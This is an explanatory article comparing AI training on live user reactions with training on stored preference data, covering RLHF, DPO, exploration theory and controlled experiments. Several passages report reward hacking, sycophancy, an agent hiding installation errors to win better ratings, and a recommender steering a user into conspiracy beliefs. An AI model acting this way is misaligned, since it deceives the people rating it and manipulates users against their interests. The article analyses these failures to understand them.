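# Learning from users in real time: how corrections, choices and behaviour during use can improve AI reasoning and action, compared with training on stored feedback

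## Live user feedback and stored preference data: the basic differences

A large language model first learns to predict how a passage of text continues. This gives it knowledge and fluency, but does not reliably make it do what a person asks. Developers therefore train it further on human judgments of its responses. Most of these judgments come from annotators, who are paid to compare or rate responses to requests that are not their own. The developer stores the judgments in a dataset and trains the model on them later.

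The people who use the finished system also judge it, often without meaning to. They correct it, keep or discard what it wrote, rephrase their requests, or stop it halfway. A developer can use these reactions, sometimes within seconds. It is hard to tell whether this makes a system reason and act better than training on stored judgments does, partly because many studies change both who gives the judgment and how soon the system uses it at the same time.

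### How training on stored preferences works

The standard procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Most later work follows the version described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). OpenAI used this version to turn the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

OpenAI hired 40 contractors, who began by writing good answers to prompts. The company trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers, using about 13,000 prompts. The trained model served as the starting policy, a rule that gives each possible response a probability in a given situation. Next, the contractors ranked several responses to each prompt, and OpenAI used rankings on 33,000 prompts to train a reward model, a second model that predicts how favourably people would judge a response. In the last step, the policy wrote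 responses to a separate set of 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them without anyone looking at them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring responses more probable.

To turn comparisons into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. Write r(x, A) for the score of response A to request x. The formula, as *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) sets it out, ties the probability that an annotator prefers A to B to the gap between their scores:

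P(A preferred to B | x) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Only the gap matters, so a score of 3 means nothing by itself. Training adjusts the reward model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. In symbols, it minimises the average of −log σ( r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected) ) over the stored pairs.

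All this assumes that people's preferences are transitive, which they may not be. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) points out that a single score can express only transitive preferences. If annotators as a group prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no three scores will reproduce their choices.

The final step needs a brake. The reward model has learned from a limited range of responses, and a policy that moves far outside that range may find text that scores well and that people would dislike. This is a case of reward hacking: raising the measured reward in a way that does not serve the purpose the reward stands for. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting policy. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) writes it as a deduction from the reward of each response y:

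r(x, y) − β × [ log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x) ]

Here π is the current policy, π₀ is the starting policy, and β sets the weight of the penalty. If β is 0.1 and training has made a response 20 times as probable as it was at the start, the penalty lowers its reward by about 0.3. Averaged over the policy's responses, the term in square brackets is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions.

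*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, which trains the policy directly on the stored pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a separate reward model. It does this by applying the Bradley-Terry formula to the policy's own probabilities. The formula still penalises drift because it measures each probability relative to the starting policy's. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes DPO as solving the same optimisation problem with fewer components.

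DPO on a fixed file of preference pairs is strictly offline training, because the developer collects all the data before training starts. RLHF with a reward model mixes offline and online training. The policy keeps generating new responses, but the reward model that scores them was trained on human judgments collected earlier.

Training on stored preference data works well, so any live alternative has to beat it. Contractors preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion, and contractors who had contributed no training data favoured InstructGPT at about the same rate. However, these contractors were judging responses to other people's requests, and Ouyang and colleagues say that the procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers.

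### Who reacts, how soon, and what changes

"Learning from users" covers several quite different designs. They can differ in who reacts, how soon the system uses the reaction, and what the reaction changes.

An annotator has to guess the purpose of a request, which the user already knows. *Hàng trăm người được thuê đánh giá hội thoại trên ChatGPT*, an article in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Gia Lai, relays an investigation by the American outlet 404 Media. It reports that paid reviewers still read users' requests to ChatGPT, work out their purpose and score the answers from 1 to 7. A user may find out later whether an answer worked, for example whether the code ran.

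David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading researchers in reinforcement learning, built a larger argument on that difference in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), which is one reason for the current interest in the subject. They object that today's systems learn from "human prejudgement", in which an expert approves or rejects an action without seeing its consequences. Such a system cannot discover strategies that its raters undervalue. Silver and Sutton want rewards to come from an action's consequences, such as exam results for a language tutor or resting heart rate for a fitness adviser. A user's own report can also count, because someone who has eaten a cake can judge the recipe better than an expert who has only read it.

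The essay supports learning from consequences more than it supports learning from users. Its leading example is AlphaProof, which started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs by people and generated a hundred million more by working with proof-checking software, with no users involved. Many user reactions are also prejudgements. A programmer who accepts a change before running it, for example, has seen no more of the consequences than an annotator would. The person with a stake in the answer is not always the better judge of it, either. The reviewers' criteria for ChatGPT include limits on excessive flattery, which some users may well reward. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

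The update interval is the time between a user's reaction and the system's use of it. It can be seconds, when the system acts on a correction in its next reply, or months, when the developer saves reactions for its next model. It can also be hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor, which makes a code editor, releases a new checkpoint (a saved version of a model's weights) as often as every five hours. A short interval keeps the data on-policy, meaning that people reacted to responses from the same version of the model that is being trained. Otherwise, the data are off-policy. A short interval also leaves less time to notice that a reaction was mistaken or that the system has drawn the wrong lesson from it.

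A user's reaction can change the context, a saved memory or the model's weights. The lightest option is to change the context, which is the text in front of the model as it writes. A correction there works at once but is lost when the conversation ends. A memory is text that the system saves and puts back into the context on later occasions. It takes up room each time, but a person can read and delete it. A change to the weights persists without any text in the context, and it affects everybody who shares the model. A developer can restore an earlier checkpoint far more easily than remove one bad lesson. Silver and Sutton count adaptation in both the context and the weights as learning, but the distinction matters a great deal for comparisons with RLHF, because a system that only takes notes still relies on what it learned from its stored training data.

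### What users' reactions reveal

User feedback is explicit when the person means to rate or correct the AI. Otherwise it is implicit, and approval or disapproval has to be inferred from the person's behaviour.

| Signal | Kind | What it reveals | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating, such as a thumbs-down | Explicit | Whether the person liked the response as a whole | People who bother to rate may differ from those who don't; a pleasing error can earn a thumbs-up |
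| Choice between responses | Explicit | Which of two responses suits this request better | Both may be bad; length or layout may decide the choice |
| Written correction | Explicit | What went wrong, and often what to do instead | The user may be wrong, or may mean the remark for this task only |
| Edit to the response | Implicit | The exact place that needed work, and a replacement | The user may have had a new idea; untouched parts may be unread |
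| Acceptance | Implicit | The response looked good enough to keep | The user may not have checked it, and faults may appear later |
| Repeated request | Implicit | The first response probably fell short | The user may simply want another version |
| Interruption | Implicit | The moment at which the user lost confidence | The mistake may lie several steps earlier; the user may have run out of time |
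| Abandonment | Implicit | The user stopped without any sign of success | People also leave without a word when they have what they came for |

Implicit signals take no effort from the user, so a system can gather far more of them than ratings. But somebody has to write the rule that turns behaviour into a score, and that rule can be wrong for whole classes of request. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a framework for training agents on what happens after each of their actions, treats a repeated request as a sign of dissatisfaction. This is sensible when a student asks again for the same homework solution, but it works poorly when somebody asks three times for a birthday verse because they want three to choose from.

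### One correction, stored in four ways

The choice of signal matters, but so does how the system takes it in, because a reaction can lose most of its content in the process. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to raise the time limit for uploads. (An agent is a model that takes a series of actions, such as opening and editing files, to complete a task.) The project has two settings files, but the program no longer loads one of them. The agent edits the unused file and reports success. The user writes, "You should have checked the file first."

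The sentence comes from Wang and colleagues, though the story around it does not. They use it to separate evaluative signals, which grade an action, from directive ones, which indicate how to change it. For the rest of the conversation, the agent needs no training, because the complaint is in its context and it can go back and repair the damage. How the developer records the complaint determines what carries over to the next conversation.

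A yes/no score records only the "no". In the simplest form of training, that mark counts against everything the agent did in the turn, including what it got right, such as the new value for the time limit. The score doesn't show that the agent skipped a check. The model could still learn to check first, but only from many such episodes, in which unchecked edits fail more often than checked ones.

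A preferred/rejected pair requires a second response. The developer can use the agent's own repair, in which it opens both files, finds the live one and edits it. The pair then includes the check, which makes it more informative than a bare "no". But the two attempts also differ in other ways, such as length, wording and the name of the file, and the training formula does not identify which difference the user cared about. The agent also wrote the repair after reading the complaint, so it is slightly inaccurate to file it as an answer to the original request.

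A note in memory can keep the instruction in words, such as "Before editing a settings file, confirm that the program loads it." The agent can follow it the next morning with no change to its weights. But someone, usually the model, has to decide how broadly the lesson applies, and the user's sentence does not even name the right file. A note to "always check files" might slow down every trivial task, while a note about this one project would not help with the next. The note also helps only if the system retrieves it at the right moment and the model acts on it.

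Training on the user's words puts the instruction into the weights. In Wang and colleagues' version, a model condenses the complaint into a short hint and adds it to the original request. The same model then calculates how probable each piece of its original response would have been if the request had included the hint. The premature edit should become much less probable, while the new time limit should stay about as probable as before. Training then moves the model's probabilities without the hint towards those it gave with the hint. This method keeps the most detail and can single out the step that went wrong. It works only when the user's message contains a correction, which "thanks, looks good" does not. If the user was mistaken, the mistake goes into the weights in the same detail.

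### "Online" and "from users" are separate properties

In online training, the current model keeps producing new responses, and a person or another model judges them during training. The feedback need not come from users, though people often talk as if it did, and a model can also learn from users without online training.

Annotators can supply either stored or fresh feedback. Running DPO on pairs that contractors labelled last year is offline training, with no user responding to the model. Ouyang and colleagues describe a repeating cycle that uses fresh judgments. Contractors compare responses from the current best policy, then OpenAI fits a new reward model to those comparisons and trains a new policy against it. In practice, most of their comparisons came from the earlier, supervised policies. In TAMER, a method from before chatbots that Lambert lists among the first to resemble modern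 RLHF, people repeatedly scored an agent's actions as it learned.

Learning from user feedback can also be offline or online. A developer that searches a year of conversation logs for replies that users complained about, and trains on them once, is learning from users offline. Cursor's rapid cycle is an example of online learning from users.

Much current online training involves no human reaction. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, describes modern practice as many rounds in which the model writes new responses and a reward model or a language-model judge scores them. If such training beats training on a fixed dataset, that is evidence that fresh responses help, but it doesn't show whether users are better teachers than annotators. A study of old conversation logs can test whether users' reactions are worth learning from, but not whether learning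 from them quickly helps. When a company replaces a model trained on annotators' stored judgments with one that learns from its users every few hours, it changes both the source of the feedback and the speed of learning, so an improvement could come from either.

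## Theory: when fresh feedback should beat a fixed dataset

A mathematical model can vary the timing of feedback while holding its source fixed, or the reverse. Researchers have used such models to make four arguments for fresh feedback: small mistakes compound, stored data have gaps, a system can choose what to ask about, and words convey more information than scores. All four apply equally to users and to annotators who watch the current model. The theoretical case for users in particular comes from work on systems that do not know what the person they are helping wants.

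### Mistakes that compound

The oldest argument comes from imitation learning, in which a system learns to copy an expert from recordings. A driving program, for example, might learn from pictures of the road paired with the expert's steering. Good drivers rarely drift onto the verge, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover. When the program makes a small error, it faces a view of the road that it has never seen, which makes another error more likely.

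Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, showed how much depends on where the program's error rate is low. Suppose a task has T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and let ε be the probability that the program acts differently from the expert. If ε is its error rate in the situations that the expert reached, a result that two of the three had proved earlier gives:

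extra cost over the expert's ≤ T² × ε

If ε is its error rate in the situations that the program itself reaches, the bound becomes:

extra cost over the expert's ≤ u × T × ε

Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards.

With an error rate of 0.01 over 100 steps, T² × ε is 100. Getting every step wrong would give the same loss, so the bound rules nothing out. The other bound is u × 1, so the extra loss is at most 1 if a mistake loses one step, and at most 10 if it loses ten. Mistakes can compound severely even well short of the T² bound's worst case. Ross and colleagues cite a task in which a program learns to predict each item in a sequence from the correct previous item, but then has to predict from its own previous answers. At the same error rate, their formula gives about 29 mistakes in 100 steps.

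Their remedy is an algorithm called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The expert first performs the task, and the program trains on the recording. Then the program performs the task, the expert marks the right action for each situation the program reached, and the program retrains on everything collected so far. This repeats until the dataset covers the situations the program tends to reach. DAgger outperformed earlier methods at steering in a 3D racing game, with a person as the expert, and at playing Super Mario Bros., with a planning program as the expert.

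The argument assumes that the expert can name the right action in any situation and that mistakes are recoverable. If one error can ruin the rest of the task, for example when a coding agent overwrites the only copy of a file, u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears. Users see an agent in the situations its own actions led to, which is where DAgger needs labels. But a thumbs-down doesn't identify the right action, and a complaint at step 40 doesn't label the mistake at step 3.

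### Responses that the dataset barely contains

Later work applied the idea to language models, where people more often compare responses than demonstrate the right one. They can only compare responses that a model has written. Suppose the starting policy gives an excellent response a probability of 0.001. A developer who samples 1,000 pairs, or 2,000 responses, can expect to see it about twice and has a 14% chance of not seeing it at all. If training raises its probability to 0.5, another 1,000 pairs will contain it about 1,000 times, and about 500 of those pairs will compare it with a different response. The developer can then use people's choices to estimate quite precisely how good it is.

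Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, formalised this as a theorem about coverage, which is how far the data include the responses a trained policy might give. They measure it by the ratio of a response's probability under the new policy to its probability under the starting policy, which is 500 in the example above. Global coverage means this ratio stays below some constant C for every possible policy. Since a policy could give any single response every time, the starting policy must give every response a probability of at least 1/C. This is a demanding condition for a model that can write almost anything. Local coverage applies the limit only to policies within a certain KL divergence of the starting policy.

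Song and colleagues proved that DPO needs global coverage to guarantee a good result, while RLHF with a reward model needs only local coverage. In both cases, the shortfall from the best policy is at most proportional to C times the square root of the error in the learned rewards, where C is larger when the data cover the relevant policies less well. C can be far smaller for RLHF because only policies near the reference policy count.

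A small example shows why DPO needs its stored data to cover more responses than RLHF does. Suppose the starting policy writes only responses A and B, each half of the time, and people like them equally. Another policy writes A and B 45% of the time each and an untested response, C, the other 10%. If the stored pairs contain only A and B, DPO's formula depends only on the ratio of their probabilities, which is the same in both cases, so it scores both policies the same. In RLHF, the policy keeps writing responses during training and is penalised for drifting from the starting policy. If it wrote C, that penalty would be infinite, because C's starting probability was zero.

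This result supports using fresh responses more than collecting fresh feedback, because Song and colleagues give the reward model no new judgments. The theorem assumes that the reward model is accurate on average over the starting policy's responses and that its scores are bounded.

They then built HyPO, which adds a drift penalty to DPO and calculates it on fresh responses that nobody has scored. On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the win rate judged by GPT-4 rose from 44.4% to 50.5%, and the KL divergence from the starting policy fell from 69 to 49. Some of the benefit of online training can therefore come without new feedback, although HyPO still scored below full RLHF.

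When the reward model is wrong about a rare response, new judgments are needed, because sampling that response more often would only repeat the error. A good but rare response may also lose its few comparisons by chance. If it would win 70% of its comparisons but appears only twice, there is a 9% chance that it loses both, and training would then probably make it even rarer.

### Choosing what to compare

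A system that collects its own data can avoid this trap by deliberately trying responses that it knows little about. Theorists judge such exploration by regret. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, define it as the gap between the total reward that the best policy would have earned and the total that the system actually earned. In symbols, over T rounds:

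regret = Σ [ J(π*) − J(π_t) ]

J is a policy's average reward minus the penalty for drift, π* is the best policy, and π_t is the policy in use in round t. A system that falls short by 0.5 in every round has a regret of 500 after 1,000 rounds. If regret instead grows with the square root of T, it might be 32 after 1,000 rounds and 100 after 10,000, so the average shortfall per round drops from about 0.03 to 0.01. Regret suits live learning because users receive every poor response the system gives while it learns.

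Systems usually limit regret through optimism, which means assuming that an uncertain option is good and trying it. A system with a fixed dataset can't test that assumption, so it should do the opposite and assume the option is bad. Chen and colleagues illustrate both approaches with an algorithm called VPO. When it fits a reward model online, VPO adds a term that favours models under which some policy could do very well. For offline training, it subtracts the same term.

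VPO's regret grows with the square root of T, but the bound contains a factor of e^(2r + r/β), where r is the maximum reward and β is the weight of the drift penalty. With r at 1 and β at 0.1, this factor is more than 160,000. In *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Li and Yan (2025) traced the problem to the comparisons that such algorithms choose.

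In their example, there are three possible responses: A is worth 1, and B and C are worth 0. VPO measures its uncertainty against a fixed reference point, which here consists mostly of A. If its first pair happens to be B and C, it has no data on how either compares with A, so its optimism makes both more probable. It then draws both responses from this new policy and compares B with C again, which provides no information about A. Li and Yan proved that, with a probability of at least 16%, every round falls short by at least 0.5 for an exponentially long time, or about 11,000 rounds if r/β is 10.

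Comparing each new response with one from the starting policy can fail too. Suppose the starting policy nearly always writes a response that scores 0, and two better responses score 8 and 6. By the Bradley-Terry formula, they would beat the poor response 99.97% and 99.75% of the time, so it would take thousands of comparisons to tell which of the two is better. If the two were compared directly, the better one would win 88% of the time.

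Li and Yan therefore draw one response from the current policy and the other from the version before it, and move the reference point along with the policy. Their regret bound avoids the exponential factor and grows as T^((β+1)/(β+2)), which is close to the square root of T when β is small. The proof covers choices from a fixed list of options, without prompts, which is a much simpler setting than a language model's.

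*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) offers a version that is practical for language models. The method uses the model's internal activations as features to describe how two responses differ, and records which kinds of difference people have already judged. It gives each pair a bonus that shrinks as similar comparisons accumulate. In the simplest case, 99 earlier comparisons of the same kind cut the bonus to a tenth. The theoretical guarantee assumes that rewards are a weighted sum of the features, and the practical version replaces the theoretical size of the bonus with an estimate from past data.

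The next section, on controlled comparisons, covers a Google DeepMind data-efficiency experiment that tests how much exploration helps in practice. The theory is harder to apply to live users. The algorithms assume that someone will compare two responses on demand, but a user normally sees only one. They also sometimes give people a response that is probably worse, to find out whether it is. Annotators are paid to evaluate such responses, but users may leave.

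### What words add to scores

Both the coverage and exploration results assume that each judgment is a single choice between two responses, but people can say much more. In *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, Xu, Nie and colleagues (2026) worked out when this extra information helps. They imagine a system that must find a hidden solution of L steps, with S options at each step. The table shows how the difficulty grows under different kinds of feedback, ignoring constant factors.

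| Feedback on an attempt | Growth in difficulty | With 10 options and 5 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole solution is right | S^L | 100,000 |
| Which step is the first wrong one | S × L | 50 |
| How to correct the first wrong step | L | 5 |
| The complete solution | Constant | 1 |

Their measure of difficulty extends a 2013 measure for learning from scores. It is roughly the longest sequence of attempts in which each could still reveal something about the rewards that feedback on earlier attempts had not settled. A system that receives only a score for the whole solution has to search every combination of steps, but if somebody points to the first wrong step, it can work out the steps one at a time.

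The table also separates rich feedback from fresh feedback. A system can learn as much from a stored complete solution as from one given live. But to correct the first wrong step, someone has to look at the system's particular attempt, and the next mistake can be found only after the system has fixed the last one, so this takes about L rounds of interaction. "You should have checked the file first", from the coding example in the previous section, is this kind of correction.

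Xu and colleagues proved that feedback is never harder to learn from than a score, provided that it distinguishes good actions from bad ones at least as well as the score does. Their general guarantee rests on three assumptions. First, the system can work out what each of its hypotheses implies about rewards, and the true hypothesis is among them. Second, it can tell whether a hypothesis fits what the person said. Third, the feedback is unbiased, meaning that the true hypothesis fits it best on average. This last assumption still holds if a user occasionally misspeaks, but not if the user firmly believes something false.

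They also wrote an algorithm, HELiX, that keeps every hypothesis that fits the feedback so far. If one action is best under all of them, HELiX takes it. Otherwise it tries the action that looks best under the most optimistic hypothesis. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet generating the hypotheses, HELiX beat ordinary step-by-step prompting at Battleship and Minesweeper, where the rules guarantee truthful feedback. Xu and colleagues are unsure whether current models can produce hypotheses that are varied and faithful enough for the theory to hold.

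### Learning the goal while helping

In an assistance game, unlike in the theory so far, the right answer can depend on who asks. The two players, a person and an assistant, receive the same reward, but only the person knows what it depends on, so the assistant has to work this out from what the person does. *AssistanceZero* (2025) traces the idea to papers by Fern and colleagues in 2014 and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in 2016. A later section covers its experiments with people.

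*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) points out, citing Shah and others, that RLHF is a restricted version of the same problem. The person can only state preferences, and developers usually collect all of these before the final training begins. An assistant in the full game could copy that procedure by asking all its questions first and acting afterwards. Its best strategy therefore can't be worse than learning a reward first, and it is better whenever it helps to wait before asking or to learn from something other than an answer.

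Suppose a manager asks an agent to prepare sales figures for a meeting. The agent estimates a 60% chance that she wants a one-page summary and a 40% chance that she wants the full table. If the right document is worth 1 and the wrong one nothing, guessing that she wants the summary is worth 0.6 on average. Asking her raises this to 0.9, after subtracting 0.1 for the time she loses. But the figures need cleaning either way, so the agent can do that first and ask when she is free. If she opens the draft in the meantime and starts cutting rows, it may not have to ask. A system that has to learn her preferences before it starts work would miss that evidence, and might ask about details that turn out not to matter.

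This is the strongest theoretical reason to learn from the user, because the assistant cannot determine what this manager wants today from other people's data, however much it has. It still needs stored data for a starting estimate of which goals are common and a model of how people with different goals behave.

If that model is wrong, the assistant's help can do harm. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) studies a person who is still finding out which of several options they like. In simulations, an assistant that allowed for this learning reduced the person's regret. An assistant that treated every choice as a slightly noisy sign of settled preferences could leave the person worse off than having no assistant. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) allows the preference itself to change between rounds, and measures the joint performance of person and assistant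 by a form of regret. These models are still small. According to *AssistanceZero*, the few earlier attempts to solve assistance games used about ten possible goals or fewer, in simple grid worlds.

### When the person cannot see the outcome

A system can learn from a person's reactions only about what that person sees. ChatGPT users, for example, rate answers drawn from web pages they have not read. Lang and colleagues model this by assuming that people form a belief about what happened and then judge it by the value they expect it to have, given that belief. Training with RLHF on such judgments finds the policy that looks best to the people judging.

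One of their examples is an agent that installs software and can suppress error messages. Suppose a failed installation is worth −5 and no attempt is worth 0. If the log shows the failure, the user rates the result −5. If the log is blank, the user might think it 90% likely that the agent never tried and 10% likely that it hid a failure, and so rate the result at its expected value of −0.5. Hiding the error raises the rating by 4.5 without improving the installation. The agent would have no incentive to hide errors if the user always assumed that a blank log hid a failure.

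Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The policy looks better because people overestimate it more. They also describe overjustification, in which the policy gives up real value so that people underestimate it less, for instance by filling the log with details the user would rather not see. They proved that if what the person sees is fully determined by what happened, any policy that looks best without being best must do at least one of these. The result extends to DPO.

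More feedback does not help, because the theorem already assumes an unlimited supply. Knowing exactly what the person believes helps only partly. In three of four small tests, a learning method with that knowledge found the best policy where ordinary RLHF had failed, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of these successes to luck. In other cases, two different sets of values would lead the person to give the same feedback, so no method could tell from it which set the person holds.

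Users may see the outcome later, but this helps only if the system waits for it. If the system learns from a reaction within seconds, that reaction can reflect only what the user could see by then. A later section describes simulated customer service in which customers thanked the agent for failures.

### When the system changes the person

Lang and colleagues assume that the person's values stay the same. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let the AI's actions change them. In one of their examples, a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who at first values this at −100. The first showing turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then values each further showing at +100, so his reactions over ten rounds add up to +800. A system that maximises his reactions as they arrive will convert him whenever it plans more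 than two rounds ahead, even though the original Bob would have wanted it never to start.

Carroll and colleagues proved a more general version for a person who has two possible sets of values and can't return to the original after changing. A system that plans far enough ahead will cause the change if the person's reactions afterwards can be better on average than any the system could get without it. They place recommender systems that learn from clicks in this category, along with TAMER, the early method in which people scored an agent as it learned.

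Stored feedback carries the opposite risk, which they call reward lock-in. A system that learns someone's values once and then acts on them will resist any later change in those values. Suppose Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, and he later lost interest. The policy that scores best on his stored preferences would draw him back in. Periodic retraining might not help, because if the system has kept his views from changing, he may state the same preferences again.

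Planning only one step ahead removes some of these incentives but not all. Clickbait, for example, gets an immediate click but reduces the user's trust later, so a system that optimises only for the next click will choose it. How far ahead a system plans is also separate from how often it updates, so a model that retrains every few hours may still be rewarded only for the user's next reaction.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which values should count, such as those the person holds at the start, at the end or at each moment. All eight either rewarded influence that people might not want or could be too cautious to be useful. Some systems, such as tutors, are meant to influence people, so the researchers also looked for a rule that would permit good influence. Their proposed rule allows a policy only if every version of the person would find it at least as good as having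 no system. In Bob's case, the only policy it allows is to do nothing.

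## Controlled comparisons of online and offline preference training

Researchers can test the theory's prediction by training the same starting model twice, once on stored comparisons (offline) and once on comparisons of its own latest responses (online), and seeing which version a single judge prefers. Such experiments go back to 2017, and the online version does better in most of them. Explanations for its advantage differ, as do findings on how fresh the data have to be.

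### Early experiments with games and crowdworkers

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots without access to the score. People compared pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent's behaviour. A reward model learned from their choices while the agent was training, so the model kept receiving judgments of the agent's current behaviour.

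The researchers tested whether that mattered by running a version that collected all its comparisons at the start of training. It performed poorly. In Pong, where each player tries to get a ball past the other's paddle, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so it repeated the same rally endlessly. The reward model had captured only part of what makes play good, and the agent maximised that part.

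This was a severe test of stored data because the early clips showed an untrained agent, whereas a language model can already write a reasonable answer when preference training begins. The comparison also used a program instead of people to choose between clips. The program picked whichever clip had the higher true score, and made 700 choices for each robot task and 5,500 for each game.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic retrained a language model with 52 billion parameters roughly once a week. Crowdworkers talked to the model and chose the more helpful of two responses at each turn. Anthropic added the new comparisons to the old ones, trained a new reward model and a new policy, and gave that policy to the crowdworkers. Bai and colleagues note that this is an unusual sense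 of "online", because Anthropic trained a new model each round instead of continuing to train the last one.

Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting models to one trained on a static dataset. But the newer models had also had about 20% more data and better training settings, so Anthropic ran a controlled experiment with two datasets of about 44,000 comparisons each. One contained only comparisons of early models' responses. The other combined about 15,000 of those with about 15,000 comparisons of responses filtered by an early reward model and about 15,000 comparisons of responses from the regularly retrained models. Anthropic trained a model on each dataset with identical settings, and crowdworkers again preferred the one trained on the mixture.

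The experiment shows that comparisons of better models' responses are more useful for training than comparisons of early models' responses. Both datasets were complete before these two runs began, so it does not show that the responses must come from the model being trained. Bai and colleagues' explanation is that their reward models had been trained on too few good responses to score them reliably. Good responses are also harder to tell apart. The final reward model predicted the crowdworkers' choices 74% of the time for the early models' responses, but only 67% for the retrained models' responses.

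### Why offline training lags

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind isolated the effect of fresh responses. Instead of people, they used a model with 11 billion parameters to relabel the response pairs in four public datasets, and they treated its preferences as the truth.

Offline training fitted the policy directly to these pairs. Online training first fitted a smaller preference model to the same pairs. The policy then generated new responses as it trained, and the smaller model judged them. Both methods used the same training formula, and neither received labels from the large model beyond the original set, so extra feedback could not explain an advantage for online training.

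Online training reached higher peak performance on all four datasets, by larger margins on summarisation and helpfulness than on the other two. It also generally performed better at the same KL divergence from the starting policy. With both methods, performance eventually fell as the policy drifted further, because each was maximising an imperfect copy of the large model's preferences.

Tang and colleagues then tested several explanations, including that online training simply covers a wider range of responses. They saved everything that an online run had generated and trained a new policy on it in random order. This barely helped, except on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two models. Training on the same data in their original order would have reproduced the online run, so timing mattered as well as coverage, which the theory emphasises. Light shuffling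 did no harm, however, which suggests that a slightly outdated policy can supply the responses.

Tang and colleagues also tested whether the stored responses were too poor. They trained offline on pairs generated by a fully trained online policy, but the result was only slightly better than the starting policy. This seems to contradict Anthropic's experiment, in which better responses helped. The results probably differ because Anthropic used the comparisons to train a reward model and then trained the policy on its own responses, whereas Tang and colleagues trained the policy directly on another model's responses, many of which it would rarely have generated itself.

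Offline policies identified the preferred response in a stored pair 60% to 70% of the time, compared with less than 50% for online policies, but they wrote worse responses. This gap in response quality narrowed only slowly as policy size increased, up to 11 billion parameters.

Two of the tests did make offline training more competitive. Stored pairs worked better when at least one of the two responses came from the starting policy, since the data then resembled what the model wrote early in training. Shuffled online data also worked about as well as online training when the model was trained only to imitate the winning response in each pair.

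### Learning after every 64 choices

Tang and colleagues trained their online policy on fresh responses but kept the preference model that evaluated them fixed. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested the effect of adding new judgments throughout training. They started with a Gemma model of about nine billion parameters and compared four ways of using up to 200,000 choices between two responses.

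| Method | Source of the responses | When the models change |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting policy | Once, after all the choices are in |
| Periodic | The policy from the last round of training | Every 25,600 choices, each time from scratch |
| Online | The current policy | After every 64 choices |
| Information-directed exploration | The current policy, with pairs selected for how much a choice would reveal | After every 64 choices |

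Information-directed exploration runs in a loop:

1. The current policy writes 16 responses to each of 64 prompts.
2. For each prompt, the algorithm selects the two responses whose comparison should be most informative.
3. The judge picks one response from each pair.
4. The algorithm adjusts the reward model slightly to fit the 64 choices.
5. It adjusts the policy slightly towards responses that the updated reward model scores highly. It does this for the same 64 prompts, then for another 64 on which the judge gives no verdict.
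6. The next batch begins with the updated policy and reward model.

The policy update in step 5 depends on a reinforcement signal, a number that determines whether a response becomes more or less probable. For response A in a comparison with B, the signal is:

P(A preferred to B) − 1/2 + ε

The algorithm counts each pair in both orders. The last term, ε, is a small positive number that the team calls an "affirmative nudge". If the reward model gives A an 80% chance of beating B, the signals without ε are +0.3 for A and −0.3 for B. With an ε of 0.05, they become +0.35 and −0.25, so training reinforces the better response more strongly than it suppresses the worse one.

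Without this small nudge, performance rose for a while and then collapsed. Going back to an earlier checkpoint avoided the collapse, and making smaller updates delayed it, but both gave worse results than the nudge.

This update penalizes the policy for drifting from a moving average of its own recent weights, rather than from the starting policy. The policy can therefore change a lot over the whole run, but only gradually.

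Step 2 requires an estimate of what the reward model has yet to learn. When an ordinary reward model predicts 50%, the two responses may be equally good, or there may be too little data to tell which is better. To separate these cases, Asghari and colleagues attached 100 small networks to the reward model, each producing its own score. The small networks start with different random weights, and part of each network never changes, so their predictions tend to agree only where the choices collected so far constrain them. They add well under 5% to the number of parameters.

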